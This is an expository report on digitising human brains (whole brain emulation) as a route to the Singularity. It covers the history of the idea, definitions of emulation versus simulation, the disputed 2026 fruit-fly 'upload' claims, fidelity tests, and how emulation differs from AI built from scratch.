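# Digitising human minds as a route to the Singularity: how it differs from building AI from scratch, and whether it is feasible or desirable

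## The Singularity and the proposal to reach it by digitising a human mind

The Singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machines surpass human intelligence and then improve so fast that nobody can predict how human affairs will change. Most people who discuss it expect those machines to be artificial intelligence (AI) that engineers design or train from scratch. In another version, engineers would copy a human brain into a computer. If they succeeded, they would have a machine with human intelligence even if nobody understood how intelligence arises.

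The proposal is to scan the structure of one person's brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model so close to the original that, when run, it behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) give this as the basic idea in *Whole Brain Emulation*, and their title is now the technical name for it; the informal name is uploading. This step would produce only one more human-level mind, but people can do things with software that they cannot do with brain tissue. A faster computer would run the model faster, and anyone with a second computer could copy it. Programmers, or the emulated mind itself, could also alter the program and keep any changes that made it more intelligent. If the more intelligent minds then did the same for their successors, the Singularity would follow.

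### What a scan would have to capture

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron collects input from other neurons and fires a spike when that input passes a threshold. The spike is an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down the cell's output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions between neurons. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and makes the next neuron either more or less likely to fire. The brain has over 100 trillion synapses, more than a thousand for each neuron.

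A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. It leaves out a good deal, including the strengths of synapses, which vary and change with use. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, a term that also covers the growth and loss of synapses and shifts in how readily a neuron fires. They think the brain learns and remembers largely through plasticity. A scan that recorded the wiring but missed the strengths might therefore capture the person's anatomy without their memories. A model with the right strengths but the wrong rules for changing them might have those memories but be unable to form new ones.

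A model of the wiring alone would also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, so it would have no moods and probably no sleep. Neuromodulators can spread well beyond a single synapse and change how large groups of neurons respond, which is partly why the same wiring works differently in a frightened animal and a sleepy one.

### Good, Vinge and the word "Singularity"

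The argument that one clever machine could lead to a Singularity comes from the British statistician Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

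Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, not to be a copy of a brain. He thought its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. But his argument applies to any machine that can out-design its designers, however it was made, so it would also cover a digitised human mind with that ability.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which technology creates entities of greater than human intelligence and existing models of the future stop working. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection lets them, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought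 minds that ran such mental trials at much higher speeds would differ from humans as much as humans differ from animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but he took von Neumann to mean ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential to the idea.

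The word has since taken on several meanings. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Between them is what he calls the core sense, Good's intelligence explosion. In this report, "intelligence explosion" means the mechanism Good described, and "Singularity" means the period of unpredictable change it would bring about, neither of which requires speed or intelligence to become infinite.

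The infinite version does rest on simple arithmetic, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers are programs running on the chips, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches four, so speed would pass every finite limit within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion, and points out that it and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. The laws of physics would eventually halt it, though in his view probably at a speed far above the human brain's.

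Digitised engineers would fit this arithmetic well, since they would run on the hardware they were improving. But speed may not be enough. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in kind. He doubted that speed alone could turn the first into the second, since a dog that lived a thousand years, however quickly, might never have a human insight. A faithful copy of a person on a fast computer is superhuman only in the weak sense. The comparison with dogs may understate what such a copy could do, because people already design computers and study brains, and a thousand years of that work done in one calendar year would be a great deal of research. Still, Good's loop requires someone to find changes that make a mind better and not just faster, and copying a brain does not supply them.

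### From Moravec to the Oxford roadmap

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He did not include copying a brain, although he cited *Mind Children* (1988), the book by Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec that had made the idea known.

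Moravec's article *After Life* (1989), which he adapted from the book, describes the transfer as an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program to model them. The surgeon compares the program's signals with those of the living tissue and adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly. The patient can then press a button that lets the program stand in for the tissue, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and repeats the process on the next layer, until the skull is empty. The patient then wakes in a new body, speeds up the program a thousandfold, copies it and starts to edit it, first to put off boredom and then to enlarge the memory. Moravec expected that people would eventually merge so many of their memories with those of others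 that "identity" would lose its present meaning.

Moravec described all the later steps of the proposal (speed, copying and self-improvement), but not as the way to reach superintelligent machines. He expected robotics and conventional AI to produce minds comparable with human ones from about 2030, without copying anyone's mind. He saw uploading as an option for people who did not want their artificial descendants to leave them behind.

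*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considered what would happen if minds were digitised before anyone could design intelligence from scratch. Robin Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist, supposed that designing intelligence might prove to be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers might match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn to model synapses, cells or clusters of cells well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. A machine that recorded the state and connections of every unit in a real brain could then assemble a model of the whole. Hanson compared this with porting software to a new kind of computer, which a programmer who knows the program's language can do without understanding what the program does. He warned that models that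 got something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

Hanson's uploads change the world because they are cheap to copy, and his paper is mainly about the effects on population and wages. The uploads' motives and abilities stay human. The period of uploads ends when someone builds human-level AI from scratch, or learns enough about the brain's large-scale organisation to modify minds substantially. Hanson found it particularly hard to project anything beyond that point. In the terms used here, his uploads come before the Singularity and may lead to it. In 2010, Chalmers formally set out brain emulation as one premise in an argument for an intelligence explosion.

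The inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to bring the Singularity to a general audience. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he prefers to say that engineers will learn the brain's methods and add them to the toolkit of AI, rather than simply copy a brain into a supercomputer, which is the plan readers often credit him with. The resulting machines then redesign themselves, and he dates the Singularity to 2045. The book places "Uploading the Human Brain" at the end of a long chapter on reverse-engineering, which means working out how the brain does what it does. Kurzweil proposes scanning an individual brain from inside, with billions of microscopic robots in its blood vessels, as a way to back people up and move them to better hardware. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, but none exist yet.

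None of this amounted to an engineering plan. On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a workshop to find out what one would involve. It invited specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology, and Hanson took part. The roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published the next year grew out of a paper they had circulated to the participants. They called brain emulation a purely theoretical technology, open to vague claims, and presented the roadmap as a first draft. To guard against such claims, they borrowed the writer Nick Szabo's rule that anyone designing a technology that does not yet exist should also list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. They thought emulation had one advantage over AI as it stood in 2008, because emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI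 had no clear measure of how far off success was.

The workshop deliberately left out the philosophy of mind, personal identity and ethics. That was reasonable for an engineering study, but anyone who wants to know what a successful emulation would be will find these subjects harder to leave out.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who write about "digitised consciousness" usually have three claims in mind. The behaviour claim is that the copy will act like the person who was scanned, remembering what she remembers, solving the problems she could solve and getting angry at the same things. The consciousness claim is that the copy has experiences, so that it feels the anger as well as showing it. The identity claim is that the copy is the person who was scanned, and that she has therefore survived.

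The surgeon's instruments in Moravec's story only compare signals, although the story makes all three seem to arrive together. The patient's assurance that nothing feels different is no better as evidence, because speech is also an output of the brain, and a program that reproduced the brain's signals would give the same assurance whether or not it experienced anything. Hanson wrote more cautiously that an upload must act as if it feels, since it must act like the original brain, and that many people will conclude that it does feel while some will doubt it.

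Only the behaviour claim matters for the Singularity. Good's machine has to design machines, and an unconscious copy of a chip designer would still design chips. Chalmers stipulates, for the purposes of the argument, that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. This lets him set aside an objection he attributes to the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still have no mind. Systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. The argument doesn't even need the full behaviour claim, because the copy has to preserve the designer's competence but not all her other traits.

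Someone who hopes to survive by uploading also needs the copy to be conscious and to be the same person. If the behaviour claim is true and the consciousness claim false, the patient dies and leaves a convincing machine that experiences nothing. If the copy is conscious but is someone else, the patient still dies, and a successor wakes up with her memories. The behaviour claim matters too. People can survive brain injuries that take away their memories and change their character, but Moravec wanted to take a full part in the future without loss of personal identity, and a copy without his memories and character would hardly have given him that.

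Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, the editor's summary of a journal issue on Chalmers's article, reports that Chalmers leans fairly confidently towards the view that an upload would be conscious, which he thinks gradual replacement of the brain tends to favour. He is undecided about whether the upload would be the same person. His argument from destructive uploading suggests that the original person would die, while his argument from gradual uploading suggests that they would survive.

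The claims would be harder to separate if consciousness did something in the brain that no computer could do. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield takes something like this view. According to Awret, she holds that the brain is non-computational and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom". If she is right, the copy would lack consciousness, and this should affect its behaviour. It would give poor advice or misjudge people, so the behaviour claim would fail along with the consciousness claim. Engineers could test the copy for such failures without first settling what consciousness is. But even if it passed every test, the patient would still not know that she would be the one to wake up.

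## What counts as a digitised mind

Before engineers can test a copy of a brain, they have to decide what it should have in common with the original. Similar behaviour is not enough, since a good impressionist can match a lot of a person's behaviour without having any of her memories. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation, two terms from computing. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. For example, an emulator for a 1980s home computer models the machine's processor and memory closely enough to run its games unaltered.

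### The formal definition

Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction into mathematics. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, meaning everything about it that affects what it does next. Let I be its input and O its output. Two functions then describe the system:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

In the first system, the function f gives the next state, and g gives the output that each state produces. A second system has state X and functions F and G. It simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same series of inputs and produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as f, though the states may have different labels as long as each state of one system corresponds to exactly one state of the other. The definition of simulation given here uses outputs because the source's wording does and the distinction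 between simulation and emulation needs them, although the source's inequality bounds the gap between the states.

A simple example is a lamp that flashes every third second and has a button that restarts the count. Its state is 0, 1 or 2. Each second, f adds one to the state, returning it to 0 after 2 or whenever someone presses the button, and g lights the lamp when the state is 0. A device that steps through red, green and blue in the same way emulates the lamp, because the colours are only new labels for the states. Another device could store the whole history of button presses and look up in an enormous table whether to light the lamp. It would flash at exactly the right moments, but it would only simulate the lamp, because its internal steps are different and it relies entirely on the table (its G) to determine when to flash.

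For a brain, x would have to include the electrical state of the neurons, the strengths of the synapses and possibly much more, and f would be the rules by which these change. A computer emulator models the bits in memory and how they change, but ignores the electronics underneath. That is enough for arithmetic, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that reproducing an analogue video effect might require a detailed model of the electronics. Nobody yet knows which details of the brain an emulator could ignore.

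Taken strictly, the definition rules out brains. In a chaotic system, even a tiny error in a model's starting state eventually makes the model diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study in which a system of three neurons could become chaotic, and they think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics. But the brain also contains a lot of random noise, and people think well despite it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would do something the original might have done, but not always what the original would have done.

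Testers would have to compare the range of an emulation's behaviour with that of the original person, so they would need to know how much the original varied. An emulation could still be accurate if it ordered tea on a morning when the original woman would have ordered coffee, but it would be faulty if it ordered tea every day for a year and she had hardly ever drunk it.

### Brains, minds and persons

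In this report, a "digitised mind" is a running emulation of one particular person's brain, whether or not it experiences anything. Sandberg and Bostrom define a brain emulation as a model of a brain's states and workings in fairly fine detail. They call it a mind emulation if it is accurate enough to produce the "phenomenological effects" of a mind, meaning its effects in experience, and a person emulation if it also emulates one particular mind. A brain emulation built from typical human wiring and synapse strengths might have experiences, but it would not be a digitised mind because it would not emulate any particular person.

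Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, took over the 2008 definition and tried to make it usable. An emulation, they write, behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". To separate emulations from simulations in practice they introduced the "minimal brain emulation", which has to meet a minimum requirement on each of seven scales. The ends of the scales are roughly these:

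| Feature | Least brain-like | Most brain-like |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly those of the whole body |
| Cell types | One kind of neuron | Many kinds, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Model of each neuron | An abstract unit that does not spike | A cell divided into compartments |
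| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster |

Zanichelli and colleagues also reserve the phrase "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the brain's neurons. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, because it could have all the right kinds of parts and still have every synapse set to the wrong strength. They therefore measure faithfulness separately, by how closely the model's predictions match a living brain.

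### Diaries, recordings and frozen synapses

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, and does well on the subjects she wrote about. Asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it will probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would contain whatever trace the event had left there, so it could either recall the event or report that it had no such memory. The diary holds far too little information to determine which of many possible brains produced it. Max Schons, who led the report, told the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, that language models are "brain simulators" in a sense, because they reproduce some human behaviour with an architecture unlike the brain's.

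Letters, recordings and decades of messages would rule out many of those brains, but they only show how she responded to what happened to her. An emulation must, by definition, respond as she would to anything. A sufficiently powerful AI might one day reconstruct her brain from a large enough archive, but most of what people remember never comes up in conversation. If the reconstruction convinced her family, that wouldn't prove much, because they would mostly ask about things they had shared with her, which the archive covers best.

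An emulation with fixed synapses has the opposite fault, because it starts from the right state but follows the wrong rules. Without plasticity, it would keep the woman's old memories but form no new ones. Zanichelli and colleagues put a completely static network at the "pure simulation" end of their plasticity scale. That seems harsh for a model that has all her connections, and it may be fairer to call it an emulation of her brain over a short period, at a level of detail that leaves out learning. The omission matters a great deal for the Singularity, because a chip designer who cannot learn would make little progress in research.

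Suppose instead that someone already has a good emulation and trains an ordinary neural network to imitate it. Information is then much less scarce, because the trainers can reset the emulation to the same state as often as they like and ask it a different question each time. The network might come to match the emulation on almost everything. But the training rewards matching answers regardless of how the network produces them, so the network is a simulation unless the trainers also make its internal activity correspond to the emulation's. This distinction would not matter for the Singularity, which depends only on behaviour.

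Researchers have already built simpler versions of these cases with fruit flies. *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, from the Janelia research campus in Virginia, describes a virtual fly controlled by a neural network that learned to mimic real flies' movements. The network doesn't copy any fly's brain, so this is plainly a simulation. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave their network the wiring of a real fly's brain, then trained it to move a simulated body by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The wiring comes from a fly, but how signals pass through it depends on what earned rewards in training, so the model falls somewhere between a simulation and an emulation.

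### The "uploaded" fruit fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that works on brain emulation, claimed to have digitised an animal. Its cofounder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards some banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, walks on and eats. His announcement, preserved in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, credited this behaviour to the emulated brain's own circuits. The next day the chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026).

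Two days after Andregg's post, the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had combined models that others had already published. The brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, came from a 2024 model whose first author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering. Each model neuron adds up its input, which gradually leaks away, and fires and resets when the total reaches a threshold. Much of this is assumption, because only the wiring and the number of synapses come from the connectome, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains. Another model predicted which chemical each synapse releases, and all the neurons share the same threshold and other electrical properties because nobody can measure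 them cell by cell.

Eon ran the brain and the body in a loop with four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model works out how this activity spreads through the network.
3. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Neurons known as DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.
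4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

The third step relies heavily on the virtual body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and a nerve cord that turns their signals into leg movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord. The engineers instead sent a few signals from the brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints, whose controllers had already been trained to imitate the walking of real flies. The brain model could therefore start the fly walking and turn it, but it did not coordinate the legs. Eon compared its command neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal affected the body, and they admitted that the activity in the fly's visual system was somewhat "decorative", since it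 had little influence on behaviour.

Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy", which he said the fly achieved using only the connections, their weights, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple firing rule. He did not say which behaviours the figure covered or how they were scored, and the technical account does not mention the figure. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, complained in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that the figure was still unexplained and that "the fly does not fly". Wissner-Gross's announcement had reported that the 2024 brain model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy.

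That earlier model made testable predictions. When its makers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to MN9, and they could see which neurons lay along the way. Experimenters then used light to activate those neurons in living flies. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, some of the predictions held and others did not. If the 91% comes from tests like these, it may be a respectable result about which neurons trigger which responses, but it would not measure the accuracy of the animal in the video.

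Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that a body with walking and grooming built in can make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. The virtual world may have hidden further failures, because the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched food and otherwise walk towards the banana could have produced much the same video.

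Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a model of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs, to the body of a virtual fly. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into signals for the fly's leg muscles, and the fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body this way.

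How far this applies to Eon depends on how the company connected its parts. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning too, whereas Eon says it chose the connections by hand and used controllers that had learned by imitation. If the company is right, a randomly wired brain would probably have done worse in the same set-up, because a taste of sugar would have had no particular route to MN9. So the connectome probably did help to select the right behaviour. But viewers were mostly impressed by the way the fly moved, which came from the body.

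The model also does not represent any one fly, so even a flawless version would not have reproduced an individual fly's mind. The wiring came from one animal and the body from a scan of another. The Carboncopies Foundation points out that the visual system follows a template that its makers derived from many copies of the same circuit and then trained on a task.

Andregg stood by his claim, telling The Verge that he did not think of uploading "as a binary concept" and describing the fly as a minimum viable product with many limitations. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not a full copy and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

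Andregg is right that emulation comes in degrees, and the seven scales of the 2025 report, which Shiu co-wrote, measure some of them. Eon's fly does well on connections and on its share of the brain's neurons. It does badly on cell types, since the model mainly distinguishes neurons that excite from neurons that inhibit. It does worse on neuromodulation and plasticity, which it largely lacks, and Andregg himself said that it could not form long-term memories. If any model with a real connectome counts as a partial upload, then Shiu's 2024 model was one before Eon gave it a body, and the term no longer indicates how much of the animal has been reproduced. Eon has a rough emulation of a fly's brain, which switches a simulated body between a handful of behaviours.

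The same confusion came back in September 2026, when Janelia and Google released the connectome of a male fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacks. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how enthusiasts soon had it playing Minecraft and Doom and trading bitcoin. The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault checked the code of as many of these demonstrations as he could and found that most had no full loop from sensation to movement (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault, 2026). The fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had overlearned one track and made little use of what it saw. It could not play other tracks, just as the diary model cannot answer questions that the diary doesn't cover.

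### How to tell whether an emulation is faithful

Zanichelli and colleagues write that the field has no standard tests. Eon Systems is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is, and the Carboncopies Foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to compare methods. The foundation mainly argues that a good score on a task proves little, because the emulation has to reach its result the way the animal does.

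One test is to record the neurons of a living animal, build the model with part of the recording and see whether the model predicts the rest. Neural activity is noisy and chaotic, so the model need not match every spike. It would pass if its activity differed from the animal's by no more than the animal's own activity varies when the same thing happens twice. Many different models can fit the same recording, however, so experimenters would also need to interfere with the brain. If silencing a neuron makes a real fly turn left, silencing its counterpart should make the model turn left too. The model should also behave like a fly when it has no task. The Carboncopies Foundation asks, for instance, whether a digital fly's internal compass works like a real fly's, and whether the digital fly switches between states in the same circumstances as a real one.

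Behaviour is still useful evidence if the situation is new and the experiment has proper controls. One control, which Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested to The Transmitter, is to scramble the connections and see whether the model behaves just as well. If it does, the behaviour is no evidence that the connectome matters. Another control is to run the body with a simple script instead of the brain.

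Nobody can yet run the strictest version of these tests on any animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Mapping the synapses also kills the animal, so the recording has to come first, and researchers rarely have both a recording and a synapse map from the same individual.

An emulation of a particular person would have to pass a further test, because it could be right about human brains in general and wrong about that person's. Before the scan, she might memorise a list of random words and keep it secret. If the emulation could recite the words, they must have come from her brain, since no diary or standard wiring diagram would contain them. She would have forgotten some of them herself, so the testers would need to know how many words she usually remembered from such lists.

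## How a digitised mind differs from an AI built from scratch

People build an AI from scratch either by writing a program by hand or, as with nearly all of today's leading systems, by training a network on data. Neither method copies a particular brain, so the AI has no original whose memories it should share. Nobody would test it with a secret word list, because its makers only need to know whether it does its job well. Most of the other differences between the two routes also follow from the lack of an original.

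| | Digitised mind | AI built from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its ability | One person's brain, shaped by evolution and a lifetime of learning | Code, or training on data |
| What its builders must understand | The brain's parts and the rules by which they change, and some of what the parts are for | How to think, for a hand-written program; how to make a network learn, for a trained one |
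| Measure of progress | Closeness to a living brain, with no standard test | Scores on tasks, on tests that soon become too easy |
| Starting motives | Those of the person scanned, if the copy is accurate | Whatever the programming or training produces |
| Inspection and change | Every part is open to view, but its structure is inherited and hard to interpret | A trained network is also hard to interpret, but its developers can train it again |
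| Prior case for consciousness | Fairly strong, because the original was conscious | Weaker, because there was no conscious original |

The last row concerns the case that someone could make before the system had said or done anything.

### Barrett and Baum's pathways

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew both routes in one diagram. Part of it covers the creation of a "seed AI", meaning an AI that can begin to improve itself. One main branch is AI of novel design, and any of four kinds would do. It could be an AGI, which could program better AI because people can. It could be a specialist, worse than people at most things but very good at coding and AI research. The other two are neuromorphic AI and a catch-all for designs nobody has thought of. The second main branch is whole brain emulation, which requires three steps:

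1. Scan one or more whole brains in enough detail.
2. Translate the images into a digital description of the brain. Software has to trace each neuron through the images, find its synapses and estimate their properties.
3. Simulate the brain by running that description on a computer.

Emulation requires three steps and fails if any of them fails, whereas building AI from scratch succeeds if any one kind of design works. If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all three would succeed only about 51% of the time. But Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, and the diagram may exaggerate the contrast. It shows AGI mostly as a single box because nobody in 2016 could list the steps needed to build it.

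The three steps also don't show all the work that emulation requires. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, divides the problem into scanning and "functionalization", which means learning the rules by which neurons respond and change. A perfect scan would be useless without those rules. Sandberg and Bostrom, whose roadmap has the same three steps, include this work under translation.

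Neuromorphic AI lies between the two routes. It borrows principles or parts from the brain without copying a whole one, and Barrett and Baum describe it as a partial emulation. It might have human patterns of thought but lack human motives. Jin and colleagues combined the two routes on a small scale when they built a network with a fly's wiring and then trained it to walk.

The boundary between neuromorphic and ordinary AI is vague. Artificial neural networks took the idea of simple units with adjustable connections from the brain, and if that were enough to make a system neuromorphic, nearly all current AI would qualify. But developers train these networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) calls such methods biologically unrealistic, though very successful.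 It seems more useful to keep the term "neuromorphic" for systems whose designers copied something specific from the brain, such as the wiring of a circuit or a rule by which synapses change. Engineers also use the term for chips that imitate neurons, but such a chip could run an emulation as well as an AI.

### How much the builders have to understand

Emulation appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon understand intelligence. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesised that builders need only a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules that turn each state into the next. They would not need to know why a piece of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is organised as it is. Some neuroscientists think, for example, that neurons in different areas fire in rhythm to mark a colour and a shape as belonging to one object. If so, an accurate model of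 the neurons will produce the rhythm even if its builders have never heard of the idea.

Builders can also make up for some ignorance with computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. A model at the top level needs relatively little computing, but its builders must know what each part of the mind does. A model of individual molecules relies mostly on well-understood basic mechanics, but needs enormous amounts of computing power and data. Most participants in the 2007 workshop expected to need a level in between, from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell.

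Anyone digitising a brain still has to choose the level of detail to simulate. A level coarser than atoms is safe only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level the finer details stop affecting what happens above. Computers have this property, unlike turbulent water. Nobody knows whether the brain has it at a convenient level. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, which shows that very small disturbances sometimes grow.

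Experimenters can look for the right level of detail without a theory of the mind. They can model a small circuit, add or remove a detail, and see whether the model gets closer to the living circuit. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend settling such questions in worms, fish larvae and flies, using wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals. But experimenters still have to decide which differences between the model and the circuit matter. Sandberg and Bostrom require a model to reproduce only what is relevant to the circuit's computation, and judging that requires some idea of what the circuit computes. They concede that emulation needs some functional understanding, both to recognise which data matter and to test the results.

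There is less room for trial and error with a human brain, because the scan destroys it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that a team that failed to record an important molecular marker could not scan the same brain again. The memo suggests that the rules for learning are the easiest to get wrong. People can lose much of their brain tissue and still think and speak, whereas antidepressants alter emotion and lost sleep badly impairs memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore be recognisable as the original person but learn differently and have different moods. This evidence is only suggestive, because drugs and sleep loss affect how neurons signal from moment to moment as well as how the brain learns.

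Repairing a faulty emulation may require knowing what each part of the brain does for the whole, which its builders were supposed to be able to do without. If an emulated woman talked normally but forgot every conversation within minutes, the scan might have missed a receptor, the software might have reconstructed her synapses incorrectly, or the model might have the wrong rule for changing them. Recordings of her brain's activity might not identify the fault, since Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters. A neurologist would suspect the hippocampus, because patients with damage there forget in much the same way.

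The engineers could instead adjust her synapses until her memory worked. That might give them a well-behaved model, but they would have fitted part of it to the behaviour they wanted, and they might overwrite some of her memories. The hypothesis is most convincing for an emulation that works first time. Repairing one that doesn't will probably require knowing a good deal about what the brain's parts are for, though still much less than a full theory of the mind.

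This would be a bigger advantage if AI built from scratch required such a theory. Hanson's 1994 scenario depended on the possibility that it would. Chalmers listed three ways to make AI without emulation: direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. He doubted only that direct programming would succeed. In machine learning, developers choose a network, some data and a measure of success, and training adjusts the network to do well on that measure. They don't need to know how the finished network works. If it fails, they can change something and train again, because they can accept any network that does the job, whereas the builders of a digitised mind have to reproduce the mind they scanned.

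### What a half-finished mind is worth

A weak AI can earn money to fund a better one, but a half-finished emulation has few customers. The makers of a program that only transcribes speech, for example, can sell it and spend the income on improving it. One intermediate goal in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for emulation is a model that produces the general activity of a brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. That would be a great scientific achievement, but the model couldn't do a job. An emulation that can do all the work of a normal human job comes much later in the roadmap.

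Hanson has accepted that whole brain emulation would become useful abruptly. In an exchange quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, he replies "Exactly" when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that gradual improvements in the technology would lead to a "very sharp threshold" in how well the emulation runs.

This makes the early stages hard to finance. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies needed to digitise a mind by who was likely to pay for them. Computer makers would improve processors anyway, and research grants would support microscopy and image analysis. But hardly anyone outside the field needed machines to handle huge numbers of tissue blocks or software to work out the properties of every synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom expected large investors to wait for working demonstrations and a plausible route to profit, and to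 ask how much of the result they would own. Late funding could buy more microscopes and computers, but would do less to fill gaps in neuroscience.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are working directly on brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* contrasts the field's modest funding with the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI. It says that money on that scale would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but that emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI.

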